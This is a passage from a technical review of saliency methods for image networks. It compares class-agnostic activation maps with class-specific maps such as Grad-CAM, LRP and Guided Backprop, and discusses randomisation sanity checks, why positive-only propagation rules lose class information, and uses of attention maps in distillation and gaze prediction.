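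| Map | LLaVA-1.5, insertion | LLaVA-1.5, deletion | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, insertion | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.406 | 0.404 | 0.417 | 0.477 |
| IGOS++ | 0.409 | 0.381 | 0.482 | 0.348 |
| TAM | 0.386 | 0.416 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| EAGLE | 0.640 | 0.205 | 0.811 | 0.213 |

A random ordering of the regions should score about the same on both tests, because showing a random half of them also hides a random half. TAM did no better than random on LLaVA-1.5. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was clearly better than random and beat both gradient-based methods, LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++. How informative TAM is therefore depends on the model.

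EAGLE, Chen and colleagues' own method, searches region by region for the parts of the image that most affect the word's probability when shown or hidden. The tests measure nearly the same thing, so EAGLE's high scores partly result from its design. It took about 436 seconds per explanation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 5 seconds for TAM.

Gu and colleagues found a similar gap on questions about whether an object is in the picture. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, LLaVA-CAM scored 0.765 on insertion and 0.774 on deletion, again no better than a random order. Their best search scored 0.935 on insertion and 0.367 on deletion.

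### Selecting regions inside the model

All these methods try to reconstruct what a finished model looked at. *Gaze Attention* (Song, Heo and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to select image regions as it writes. The image tokens are grouped into square regions, and each region is summarised by the average of its keys. For every new token, each attention head compares its query with these averages and attends only to the regions that match best. In one example, the selection moved from the flowers to the cat and then to the grass as the model described each.

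The model averaged 60.4% over the image benchmarks when each head could use 72 of the 576 image tokens at each step, compared with 59.7% for ordinary attention. A head can't draw directly on a region it hasn't selected. But information from that region can still reach the answer through other heads, which can select different regions, or through four extra tokens that summarise the whole image and always remain available.

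## Why do some methods keep the two apart?

Some methods compute only an activation map, and others compute both kinds of map but never merge them. Researchers state some of the reasons, such as speed and independence from a classifier's mistakes. Other reasons are inferences from how the methods work.

### No task to choose

A network trained without labels has no output unit on which to place a prior, but it does have activations. Eigen-CAM, which Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020) introduced in *Eigen-CAM*, needs nothing else. It arranges the activations of the last convolutional layer in a matrix O, with one row per place and one column per channel, and factorises it:

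O = U Σ Vᵀ

The first column of V, v₁, is the mixture of channels that accounts for the largest share of the activation in the image. The map, O v₁, measures how strongly that mixture is present at each location.

In the toy picture, the rows are (4, 0, 2) for the cat, (0, 3, 2) for the dog and (0, 0, 5) for the fence. The main mixture is about 0.35 cat features, 0.19 dog features and 0.92 texture, so the map is 3.2 for the cat, 2.4 for the dog and 4.6 for the fence. The fence scores highest whichever animal one asks about.

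Bany Muhammad and Yeasin left the task out of Eigen-CAM's maps even though they tested it on ordinary classifiers, which have one. They argue that a network can have good features and still misclassify an image, in which case a map traced back from the wrong output will be wrong too. For one photograph, VGG-16 gave "dogsled" a probability of 54% and "collie" 13%, and Eigen-CAM still marked the collie. When they added faint noise designed to fool the classifier, Grad-CAM's maps changed but Eigen-CAM's stayed almost the same. That stability is useful for finding an object such as the collie, but a map that looks the same before and after the noise can't show why the classifier's answer changed.

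Eigen-CAM's boxes around ImageNet objects had an error rate of 47.7% on VGG-16, compared with 55.2% for the best earlier method. On ResNet-101, its error rate was higher than CAM's, at 55.3% compared with 48.3%. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin scored the earlier methods only on correct predictions but scored Eigen-CAM on all 50,000 images, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, do give the missing class output as a reason. Their networks have no classifier and learn to place images of the same class close together in feature space. Eigen-CAM worked on these networks unchanged, but to use Grad-CAM, the researchers had to train a linear classifier on the learned features and pass gradients back through it.

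In a deletion test (lower is better), Grad-CAM scored 0.10 and Eigen-CAM 0.13 on 50 ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, they scored 0.27 and 0.26. Specifying a target class made little difference when explaining the predicted class, but it lets Grad-CAM explain other classes too, which Eigen-CAM can't do.

Lacking a task therefore justifies starting with an activation map, but not relying on it alone once someone has labelled examples. CDAM, for instance, can take its task from ten example pictures.

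### Detected but not used

Activations show what a network detected, and a class map estimates what it used for one output. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues found in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) that the two can differ even for a single unit. Researchers commonly find out what a unit represents by collecting the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which the unit contributes most to a chosen output, so one unit can have different examples for different classes.

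*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) applies the same distinction to the kind of calculation behind Eigen-CAM. Its method searches for directions that are relevant to the output, and it can ignore directions in which the activations vary a lot without affecting the output. Texture is an example in the toy network, where it dominates the Eigen-CAM map but doesn't affect the choice between cat and dog.

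Both works favour relevance over activation, and neither argues for showing two maps, so the case for two maps is an inference. Suppose the toy picture also has a watermark and a patch of sky. A fourth channel responds to the watermark with an activation of 6, but its output weights are zero. The sky activates no channel.

| Place | Summed activations | Map for "cat" | Product, with negative values set to zero |
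|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Dog | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Fence | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Watermark | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product is zero at the dog, the watermark and the sky, even though the three cases differ. The dog counted against "cat", the network detected the watermark but didn't use it, and the sky had no activation. A reader can tell all three apart by comparing the first two columns, but not from FastCAM's non-class map.

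An engineer looking for shortcuts would want to know about the watermark. The classifier's output does not currently depend on it, but the classifier already has a feature for it, and retraining the last layer on new photographs could make the output depend on that feature.

A place with high activations and a zero in the class map can still affect the class's logit. If cat features and dog features both had an activation of 3 at the same place, their contributions to "cat" would be 3 and −3. The map would show zero there, even though removing either set of features would change the logit.

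Achtibat and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting LRP to one channel at a time and making a separate map for each. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted the head, but the channel maps showed that the most relevant feature was a dotted texture, mainly on the bird's body.

### Evidence against a class

Summed activations are never negative, so they cannot show evidence against a class. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) gives as one reason for preferring LRP that its values have a clear meaning as evidence for or against a class. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) excludes absolute gradients from its comparison because they hide this distinction. It also reports that one method's assumption that there is no negative evidence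 was false on the tasks tested.

These are arguments for keeping the sign, but only some ways of merging remove it. Adding the activations to the signed class map gives the dog 5 − 2 = 3, which turns evidence against "cat" into apparent support. Multiplying them gives −10, which keeps the sign. The product loses the dog's negative sign only if negative values in the class map are first set to zero or the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The sign is therefore a reason to avoid sums and truncation, but not all merging.

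Truncating negative values helps when the goal is to find an object. Selvaraju and colleagues report that keeping them in Grad-CAM raised its localisation error by 15.3%. Drawing a box around a cat doesn't require knowing that a dog in the image lowered the score for "cat".

The sign can also be less meaningful than it looks. Oh and Noh point out that one can reverse it without changing any prediction. In the toy network, subtracting 1 from the texture weights of both animals makes those weights −0.5 and lowers both logits by 9, to −3.5 and −5.5. The probability of "cat" stays at 88%, but the fence's value in the map for "cat" changes from 2.5 to −2.5.

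Subtracting the map for "dog" cancels this change, so a negative value is easiest to interpret in a map that compares two named classes.

Showing an activation map beside a signed class map is most useful when a person is diagnosing a network and wants to find unused features or opposing evidence. The colour scale should stay fixed when comparing classes, because rescaling each map separately hides differences in strength. A single map is better when a program must choose one place, such as where to crop an image or draw a box. It is also enough for a reader who only wants to know what supported one output.

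### The cost of adding a class

An activation map requires only a forward pass. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin list this among Eigen-CAM's advantages, although Eigen-CAM must also factorise the activations. FastCAM's activation map has the same advantage.

However, this saving disappears in the many convolutional networks that end in pooling and one linear layer. In *Class Attention Transfer Based Knowledge Distillation*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2023) reverse these two steps, applying the output weights at every place before pooling. The logits don't change, because both steps are linear, but the forward pass now produces a CAM for every class. Saving computation is therefore hardly a reason to leave the class out in these networks.

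Keeping the two apart matters more in transformers and in networks with several layers after the last grid. CDAM, for example, needs a gradient, whereas the attention weights are available after an ordinary forward pass.

Even one forward pass takes a lot of computation if the purpose of the map is to avoid processing the whole image. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) uses DINO's attention to choose which parts of an image to classify. Its main procedure runs the network once for the map and again for the classification. Computing the map from a 128 by 128 pixel copy of the image, instead of 224 by 224, reduced the computation in the first run and kept accuracy close to the original.

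### Separate signals for training

Attention maps can also help to train networks. Zagoruyko and Komodakis trained a small network, the student, to match the maps of a larger one, the teacher, while it learned to classify images. They tried two kinds of map separately:

- For activation maps, they summed the squared activations at each place, scaled each map to a length of 1 and penalised differences between student and teacher.
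- For gradient maps, they penalised differences in the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixels. This loss depends on the correct label, so the map includes a task.

The teacher's forward pass already produces its activation maps, but matching gradients takes a second round of backpropagation because the training step has to differentiate a gradient. The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10, with a student of 0.2 million weights.

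| Addition to ordinary training | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| Keep the student's gradients small | 12.5 |
| Match the teacher's gradient maps | 12.1 |
| Match the teacher's output probabilities | 12.1 |
| Make gradient maps flip when the image flips | 11.8 |
| Match the teacher's activation maps | 11.2 |

Activation maps did best, but each figure comes from a single run, and Zagoruyko and Komodakis trained a different teacher for the activation maps. Keeping the student's gradients small and making them flip with the image both require no teacher, yet the flipping method beat matching the teacher's gradient maps. So part of the benefit of matching gradients may come from making the student's gradients more regular, rather than from learning which pixels matter to the teacher.

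Zagoruyko and Komodakis showed that each kind of map is useful alone. On ImageNet, for example, activation maps lowered the error of a ResNet-18 from 30.4% to 29.3%. But Zagoruyko and Komodakis didn't report a run with both kinds, so their results don't show that separate signals work better than a combined one.

Guo and colleagues argue for a combined signal. They consider the earlier method less competitive and object that it doesn't explain why attention should help with classification. Their student networks match the teacher's CAMs for all classes. A small network trained only on CAMs from a ResNet-50 reached 76.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.3% for the ResNet-50.

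Scaling each CAM to a length of 1 is meant to hide the teacher's prediction, but it doesn't hide it fully. In the toy network, the scaled map for "cat" still has a higher total (0.93) than the one for "dog" (0.63). The student may therefore have learned partly from the teacher's answers. Fine spatial detail wasn't necessary, since one student reached 72.5% with maps shrunk to 2 by 2 and only 67.9% with 8 by 8 maps.

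Recent work on vision transformers transfers self-attention weights, which don't depend on a chosen class, from a teacher model to a student. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 families. Attention from seven families helped, by up to 13.9 percentage points over training from scratch. Attention from the other four made the student worse, by up to 5.1 points. Those students lacked some of their teachers' components, such as a learned rescaling of each layer's output. When untrained versions of these components were added, attention from all four families improved the student. How well a teacher's attention located objects didn't predict whether the transfer would work.

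In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) found that a student network could copy its teacher's attention almost perfectly and still be less robust to unusual images, such as sketches. On average, the student's attention was 97 times closer to the teacher's than was the attention of a network fine-tuned from the teacher's weights. Longer training reduced the robustness gap to below the study's threshold in two of three runs, although the attention hardly changed. Altering the attention had no detectable effect on robustness. Ponnock concludes that, in this setting, attention maps show which parts of an image a model attends to, but not what it has learned.

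### Predicting people's gaze

Because gaze models aren't meant to explain a network, they don't need a separate map for each output. The model of Murabito and colleagues, SalClassNet, does include a task, but the user never chooses a class. One network computes a saliency map of 10 by 10 places, and a second classifies the image with this map as an extra input channel. The training loss is

L = 0.2 · L_C + L_S

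where L_C is the classification loss and L_S is the squared difference from recorded human gaze. Murabito and colleagues describe the classification loss as class-agnostic and as their only top-down signal. They contrast this with Excitation Backprop. Their training favours maps that help to tell dog breeds apart in general, so the finished model gives one map per image.

On photographs of dogs, SalClassNet's maps had a correlation of 0.461 with human gaze, compared with 0.432 and 0.428 for two gaze models fine-tuned on the same data. The classifier identified the breed correctly 67.1% of the time from the image alone, 68.4% with recorded gaze as the extra channel and 70.5% with SalClassNet's maps. Murabito and colleagues attribute the maps' advantage over recorded gaze to training the two networks together. Joint training also gives the classifier more layers to adapt, so the maps may not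 account for the whole gain.

Dallain and colleagues tested more directly whether predicting gaze and finding useful evidence are different goals. They revealed each image in up to ten small squares, choosing the squares with either DINO's attention or a gaze model, and classified the visible parts after each step. UNISAL, one of the gaze models, predicts human gaze better than DINO's attention does, but DINO's squares gave about 5 percentage points higher accuracy throughout. The comparison somewhat favours DINO, because it had trained on ImageNet, the source of the test images, and its squares covered more of each image than UNISAL's.

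*TDSal* (Mizrakli and Capin, 2026) takes the task as a written instruction, such as counting people or detecting emotion. The model converts the instruction into a token and adds it to tokens from the image. A small transformer mixes the tokens, and a decoder produces the gaze map. The training and test data contain 1,968 pairs of images and gaze maps, recorded under four tasks.

In their examples, the predicted map moves when the instruction changes. But removing the instruction hardly affected the overall scores:

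| Version | Correlation | KL divergence (lower is better) | NSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.644 | 0.960 | 3.63 |
| Without the task | 0.651 | 0.966 | 3.68 |
| Without the transformer | 0.690 | 0.868 | 4.00 |

NSS measures how high the map is at the places where people looked. The paper lists two NSS values for the full model, 3.46 and 3.63, and the gap between them is larger than the effect of removing the task. Each version was also trained only once.

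Mizrakli and Capin respond that overall scores may not show whether attention moves in a way that fits the task. That is plausible, because some of the photographs are crowd scenes, where faces probably attract the eye under any of the four instructions. A better test would compare the map for one task with gaze recorded on the same photograph under that task and under another. If the map matched both equally well, the written task would add nothing to the prediction.

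## Can the activations drown out the class?

Even when a map multiplies activations by a task prior, the activations can determine almost all of the result. The risk is greatest in methods such as Excitation Backprop, which multiply by the activations again at every layer of the backward pass. After enough layers, the map may show where the network responded and contain almost no information about the chosen class. Researchers have looked for this problem by replacing a network's weights with random numbers and by switching the output that the map explains.

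### Scrambling the weights

A network's weights store what it learned in training, so a map that explains its decisions should change when those weights do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turn this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and recompute the map. Then they randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random. In another version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others as they were.

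A purely bottom-up map always fails the first step because it doesn't use the output weights. In the toy picture of a cat, a dog and a fence, the summed activations are 6, 5 and 5 whatever those weights are. The CAM for "cat" multiplies the activations by the output weights, so it changes when the weights do.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 steps, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, which lets only positive signals flow backwards, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's map by Grad-CAM's. The maps from both hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Part of that result came from a software bug, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. The bug had kept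 both kinds of map identical once the randomisation reached the early layers. But in their own runs, Guided Backprop's map still stayed the same when they randomised only the last layer.

Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure used to compare the maps. One measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch and equals 1 for identical maps. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed about as high as Guided Backprop's.

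Adebayo and colleagues tested maps that multiply each pixel by its gradient. After they randomised several blocks of the network's layers, a bird's outline was still visible in the map for its photograph. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after stayed high if they ignored the signs, but with the signs it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they multiplied an image by random numbers instead of the gradient, the image's structure still dominated the product, so one factor can determine how a product looks even when the other is pure noise.

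In their second test, they randomly reassigned the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned nothing that applies to new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but Guided Backprop still highlighted parts of the picture that a viewer could take for evidence. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces similar pictures.

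### Why positive shares converge

Sixt and colleagues tested methods that replace the gradient with their own propagation rule, including Excitation Backprop, several versions of LRP, deconvolution and Guided Backprop. Of these, only DeepLIFT produced maps that clearly depended on the later layers. When they applied the version of LRP that is identical to Excitation Backprop to one photograph, using VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost the same.

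They traced the problem to the shares that the rule hands down. At each layer, a lower unit gets a share in proportion to its activation times its positive weight. The shares for one layer form a matrix Z with no negative entries, and the map is a product of these matrices and the prior:

map = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_n · prior

where Z₁ belongs to the lowest layer. Sixt and colleagues proved what happens to such a product as it gets longer. Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be non-negative matrices of limited size that approach a limit. Assume that no column is zero, either in the matrices or in the limit, and that no two columns of the limit are orthogonal. For non-negative columns, being orthogonal means that two upper units have no contributor in common. Under these conditions, the product tends to a matrix of rank 1:

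A₁ · A₂ · A₃ · … = c γᵀ

where c and γ are vectors. Multiplying this matrix by any prior v gives c · (γᵀv), which is the pattern c times a single number. That number disappears when software rescales the heat map, so every prior produces the same picture.

Geometrically, each column of the first matrix is an arrow, and because the entries are non-negative, the arrows lie together in a cone. The columns of A₁A₂ are sums of those arrows with non-negative weights, so they lie inside the same cone. Multiplying by each further matrix sums the new arrows in the same way, and the cone narrows until they all point in almost the same direction.

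Suppose every layer has two units. Each unit passes 0.6 of its share to the unit directly below and 0.4 to the other, so the matrix has the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Putting the whole prior on class A gives a map of 0.6 and 0.4 after one layer, and putting it on class B gives 0.4 and 0.6. The maps differ by 0.2 at each unit. Every further layer multiplies the difference by 0.2, so after five layers it is 0.0003.

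The activations determine which pattern remains. Suppose the first unit in every layer becomes twice as active while the weights stay the same. It then receives a larger share from the unit above it (0.75 instead of 0.6) and from the other unit (0.57 instead of 0.4). The table gives the share of the total that reaches the first position.

| Layers | Equal activations, class A | Equal activations, class B | First unit twice as active, class A | First unit twice as active, class B |
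|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.705 | 0.673 |
| 5 | 0.5002 | 0.4998 | 0.6957 | 0.6955 |

When the activations are unequal, the first location has the highest value in both classes' maps from the first layer on. After five layers, a reader could no longer tell the two maps apart.

The orthogonal-columns condition matters for convolutional networks. A 1×1 convolution connects each position only to the same position in the layer below, so units at different positions share no inputs. The mixture of channels at each position converges, but the total amount each position receives can still depend on the class. Larger kernels overlap and so mix neighbouring positions, but more slowly than dense layers, which connect every unit to all units in the layer below. Some coarse class information can therefore survive in the convolutional layers after the fine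 detail has become fixed.

### What the experiments add to the theorem

The theorem is about infinitely long products, but a network has a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with sizes like those in VGG-16. The non-negative chains converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the columns of each product were identical up to rounding error.

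They also tested a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 200 images per test. In the random-logit test, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a class chosen at random. The two maps had an SSIM very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. When they randomised the weights from the top layer down, the methods split into the same two groups, and the affected methods' maps stayed similar even when some of the convolutional layers were random.

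They measure how the information fades from layer to layer with their own metric, cosine similarity convergence. They replace the signal at a chosen layer with two random vectors and propagate both downwards. At each lower layer, they compute the cosine of the angle between the two results, which is 1 if the results point in the same direction. With five random vectors per image, this gave 1,000 paths. Nearly all the methods reached a cosine of at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and a version of LRP that equals gradient times input in networks with ReLUs. For the positive-only rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

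The residual connections in ResNet-50 carry part of the signal past each block unchanged, which slows the loss of class information but may not prevent it. In the small example, suppose that half of every share takes this route. The difference between the two maps then shrinks to 0.6 of its value per block instead of 0.2, and after five blocks it is still 0.08. After ResNet-50's 16 blocks, it is again 0.0003. This is only an illustration, but it fits the convergence that Sixt and colleagues measured on ResNet-50.

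The proof covers only rules that pass on positive shares. It doesn't cover Guided Backprop, because that method applies a further non-linear step to the signal, or LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, because that rule includes negative contributions. Sixt and colleagues found by experiment that these methods also ignore the later layers, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

Another limitation of the cosine measure is that, in convolutional layers, it compares the mixture of channels at each location separately, whereas a heat map sums the channels and shows differences between locations. Two maps could therefore have the same mixture of channels at every location but differ in which locations they highlight. The random-logit test compares finished heat maps, so it is more direct evidence that these methods lose information about the class.

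### How negative evidence keeps the classes apart

DeepLIFT explains the difference between the network's output for an image and its output for a reference, such as a blurred copy of the image. It keeps positive and negative contributions in two streams, and a contribution that passes through a negative weight moves to the other stream. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged like the rest. Without the exchange, the negative stream uses only negative weights, and the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries, so both streams behave like the positive-only rule.

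If we change each 0.4 in the small example to −0.4, the maps after five layers are about 0.5 and −0.5 for class A, and −0.5 and 0.5 for class B. The two classes remain opposites however many layers we add.

A few negative entries aren't always enough to prevent the convergence, as LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 shows. Raising the settings to α = 5 and β = 4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier. Some practitioners use signed shares in the dense layers and LRP with α and β in the convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16, these combined maps did change, but mostly in how strongly each region was highlighted, while the details inside each region stayed the same.

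Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, replaced the fixed rules with learned ones. They trained an inverse for each layer to reconstruct the layer's activations as closely as possible from the signal above it. These inverses can have negative weights. Their maps were very sensitive to the class, while those from most of the older methods with modified rules were not.

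### Why Excitation Backprop can still find objects

These results seem hard to reconcile with Excitation Backprop's good scores for locating objects. One likely explanation for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the method, took their maps from intermediate layers, while Sixt and colleagues followed the signal down to the first convolutional layer. A map at an intermediate layer is the product of fewer matrices than a map at the pixels.

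Another reason is that the contrastive version subtracts "non-elephant" from "elephant" right after the output layer and then propagates the difference. In the small example, this is like starting with 1 on class A and −1 on class B. Whatever the classes share cancels, and after five layers 0.0003 is left at one place and −0.0003 at the other. Rescaling the map makes this remainder visible, and the Pointing Game depends only on where the highest value is.

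Sixt and colleagues accept that contrast makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but they argue that it doesn't remove the cause of the problem. They expect the maps to become less sensitive to the class again with more dense layers. The arithmetic supports this, because in a larger network the remainder would also tend towards one pattern, so contrastive maps for different classes would look alike apart from the sign.

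The results also depend on the choice of images. Without contrast, Excitation Backprop compared best with other methods on photographs with one main object, which a map can find without any class information. Together, these findings are consistent with the method losing much, but not all, of the class information. Running the random-logit test on maps from the layers that Zhang and colleagues used would check this directly.

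### How much should a faithful map change?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that the randomisation test and faithfulness tests disagree. Using three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, one after another, with blurred copies. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP identified more influential patches than the plain gradient or gradient times input, although they do worse on the randomisation test.

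This is consistent with the finding that such maps ignore the class, because most of these photographs have only one main object. But it means that a map can score poorly for randomisation and still be useful.

Part of the disagreement comes from the way SSIM treats noise. For corresponding patches A and B of two maps, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both patches are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. Binder and colleagues proved that, with the average brightness fixed and no negative covariance expected, no map can do better than this. A method that draws random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so a low SSIM may reflect the noise as much as any sensitivity to the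 weights.

Their other argument is that a faithful map should partly survive the randomisation. They write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g is the layers above, which are randomised. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever weights g has. A faithful map must therefore give the pixel a value of zero both before and after the randomisation.

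They demonstrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomising the rest in five different ways. In LRP maps of both the original and the randomised networks, faces, hats and the outline of a fish stood out, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed weak. The lake and the grass were already weak in a map they made for the sum of the activations at layer 12, without any class. The pattern that survived randomisation thus largely reflected the bottom-up salience of the trained layers.

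Large activations also tend to persist. Suppose the activations in one group are at least K times as large as those in another, and the next layer has random weights with a mean of zero. Binder and colleagues worked out how likely the weaker group is to contribute more than the stronger one when the stronger one's contribution is positive. For K = 5, the probability is about 6% if the groups have the same number of members, and 25% if the weaker group has 25 times as many. Strongly active regions will therefore usually dominate the map even after randomisation.

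In networks with skip connections, randomising a layer may not change the prediction much. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution in the last stage of a ResNet-34, the logits across all 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. LRP maps for the correct class also looked almost the same, because most of the evidence passed through the skip connection. The part of the map that went through the random weights did change, but it was weaker. A completely different map would have been misleading, because the network had hardly changed.

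Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether a map depends on the weights at all, but they object to using it to rank methods that pass.

Their reply applies less to the random-logit test, where the network keeps all its trained weights and only the chosen class changes. Some similarity is expected there too, because places that the lower layers don't respond to should be dark in the maps for both classes. But this can't justify near-identical maps when the evidence for a cat and a dog lies in different places. The warning about noise does apply, because an SSIM of 0.4 to 0.8 shows that a method's maps depend on the class, but the difference between them could partly be noise.

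### Guided Backprop redraws the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why Guided Backprop produces such clear pictures. They started with a network of one convolutional layer and one output layer, both with random weights. For each patch of the image, the plain gradient is the sum of the filters that responded to the patch, each multiplied by its output weight. About half of the output weights are negative, so the sum is noise.

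Guided Backprop keeps only the positive output weights. The sum then becomes a weighted average of the filters that responded. A filter responds to a patch when it resembles the patch at least slightly, and averaging cancels everything else. If w is a random filter, c is the standard deviation of its weights and y is the patch, then

E[w, counted as zero unless w · y > 0] = (c / √(2π)) · y / ‖y‖

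The average points in the direction of the patch itself. Repeating this for every patch roughly reproduces the image, whichever output one chooses.

The number of filters needed depends on their size. Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 are enough to keep the error below 0.1 for filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours. Fully connected layers have no small patches to average over, and in one comparison 70,000 fully connected units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters. Deconvolution produces noise in the simple network. It begins to recover the image when the network has max pooling, because pooling tends to select the units that responded.

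After training, the first layer mostly detects edges, so uniform patches disappear, and later layers filter out more of the background. This filtering still doesn't depend on the chosen class. In VGG-16, the units of the first dense layer receive such similar distributions of weights that Guided Backprop gives almost the same map for each of them. Any positive mixture of these maps looks the same too.

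Nie and colleagues confirmed this on 10,000 ImageNet images by comparing the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The plain gradient maps were much farther apart than the Guided Backprop maps. They also added faint noise to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backprop map hardly changed. When they loaded the trained convolutional layers but left the dense layers random, Guided Backprop produced almost the same map as it did for the fully trained network.

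*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) nevertheless found a setting in which Guided Backprop passes the randomisation test. The images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted that object in the trained network, and its map for a random network looked different. The two findings are compatible because training on such a task can teach the convolutional layers to ignore the other object, and Guided Backprop shows what those layers pass on. Its map therefore reflects the task the network learned, as bottom-up salience does, but it can't show the difference between two outputs of the same network.

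### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies show how much the result depends on the metric used to compare two maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested SplitLRP, which splits the network into a difference of two convex functions. Its maps barely changed when measured by rank correlation or a comparison of edge directions, but they did change when measured by SSIM, with values of about 0.45 to 0.56.

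*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a sharper conflict between similarity measures, for a vision transformer that produces its own maps. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine of 0.963, but their rank correlation was negative and their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. A high cosine alone is weak evidence that two heat maps agree, because smooth maps without negative values always have a fairly high cosine. In the small example with equal activations, the cosine after five layers is above 0.999999, even though the two maps still rank the places in opposite order.

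For another transformer, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the rank correlation after randomisation was low and the ordinary correlation was somewhat higher, and concluded that its maps do depend on the weights.

The data and the type of network also matter. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) tested explanations of weather and climate models that work on a graph of locations. Integrated gradients, which multiply the input by gradients averaged along a path from a reference input, had done poorly in earlier randomisation tests. Here they did fairly well, both for a forecast of Hurricane Laura and for two sets of 50 other predictions. Gradient times input was about as sensitive. Binder and colleagues point out that the earlier tests ignored the signs of these maps, and that integrated gradients pass when the signs are kept.

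Passing the randomisation test also doesn't guarantee that a map can separate similar classes. Grad-CAM changes when the weights do, yet it failed Williamson and colleagues' overlap test on three of four networks. It passed on DenseNet, so they trained DenseNet on CIFAR-100 five times from different random starts to check whether the pass was due to a lucky training run. Every method they compared passed each time.

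*Playing the Network Backward* compares the paths behind the maps instead of the maps. The distance between two sets of paths ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no shared paths). The paths changed sharply as soon as the top layer of a network was randomised, but the maps often changed much less. On ViT-B/16, one LRP map kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original after full randomisation, the highest of all the methods tested.

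In the small example, the paths for class A and class B start at different output units, so the two sets share no paths and the distance between them is 1. Yet after five layers, their maps are almost identical. The paths can thus contain information about the class that is lost when the method adds them up at each location. Comparing paths can help a researcher find where that information was lost, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the heat map.

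## Do combined maps explain a model better?

A combined map can be better than its parts in four ways. It can localise better, so that its high values fall on the object that people marked. It can be more faithful, so that altering the places it ranks highest changes the output most. It can be more sensitive to the class. And it can help people learn something true about the network, such as which photographs the network will get wrong.

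A gain on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a gain on the others. Networks respond strongly to objects, so an activation map of a photograph with one dog will often peak on the dog. The map can therefore score well for localisation even if it contains no information about the decision. Random noise can pass a test of class sensitivity and be useless in every other way.

### The tap beside the sink

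Localisation and explanation conflict in three of Zhang and colleagues' maps. The map for "father" highlights a child, which they treat as a clue to what the classifier had learned. But the map for "sink" highlights a tap and the map for "skis" highlights poles, and they present both as typical failures. The Pointing Game also counts both as misses.

Yet in all three cases, the network may have learned to treat one thing as a sign of another. If so, the maps correctly show a fault in the network. A map that peaked on the basin would have counted as a hit but hidden the network's shortcut.

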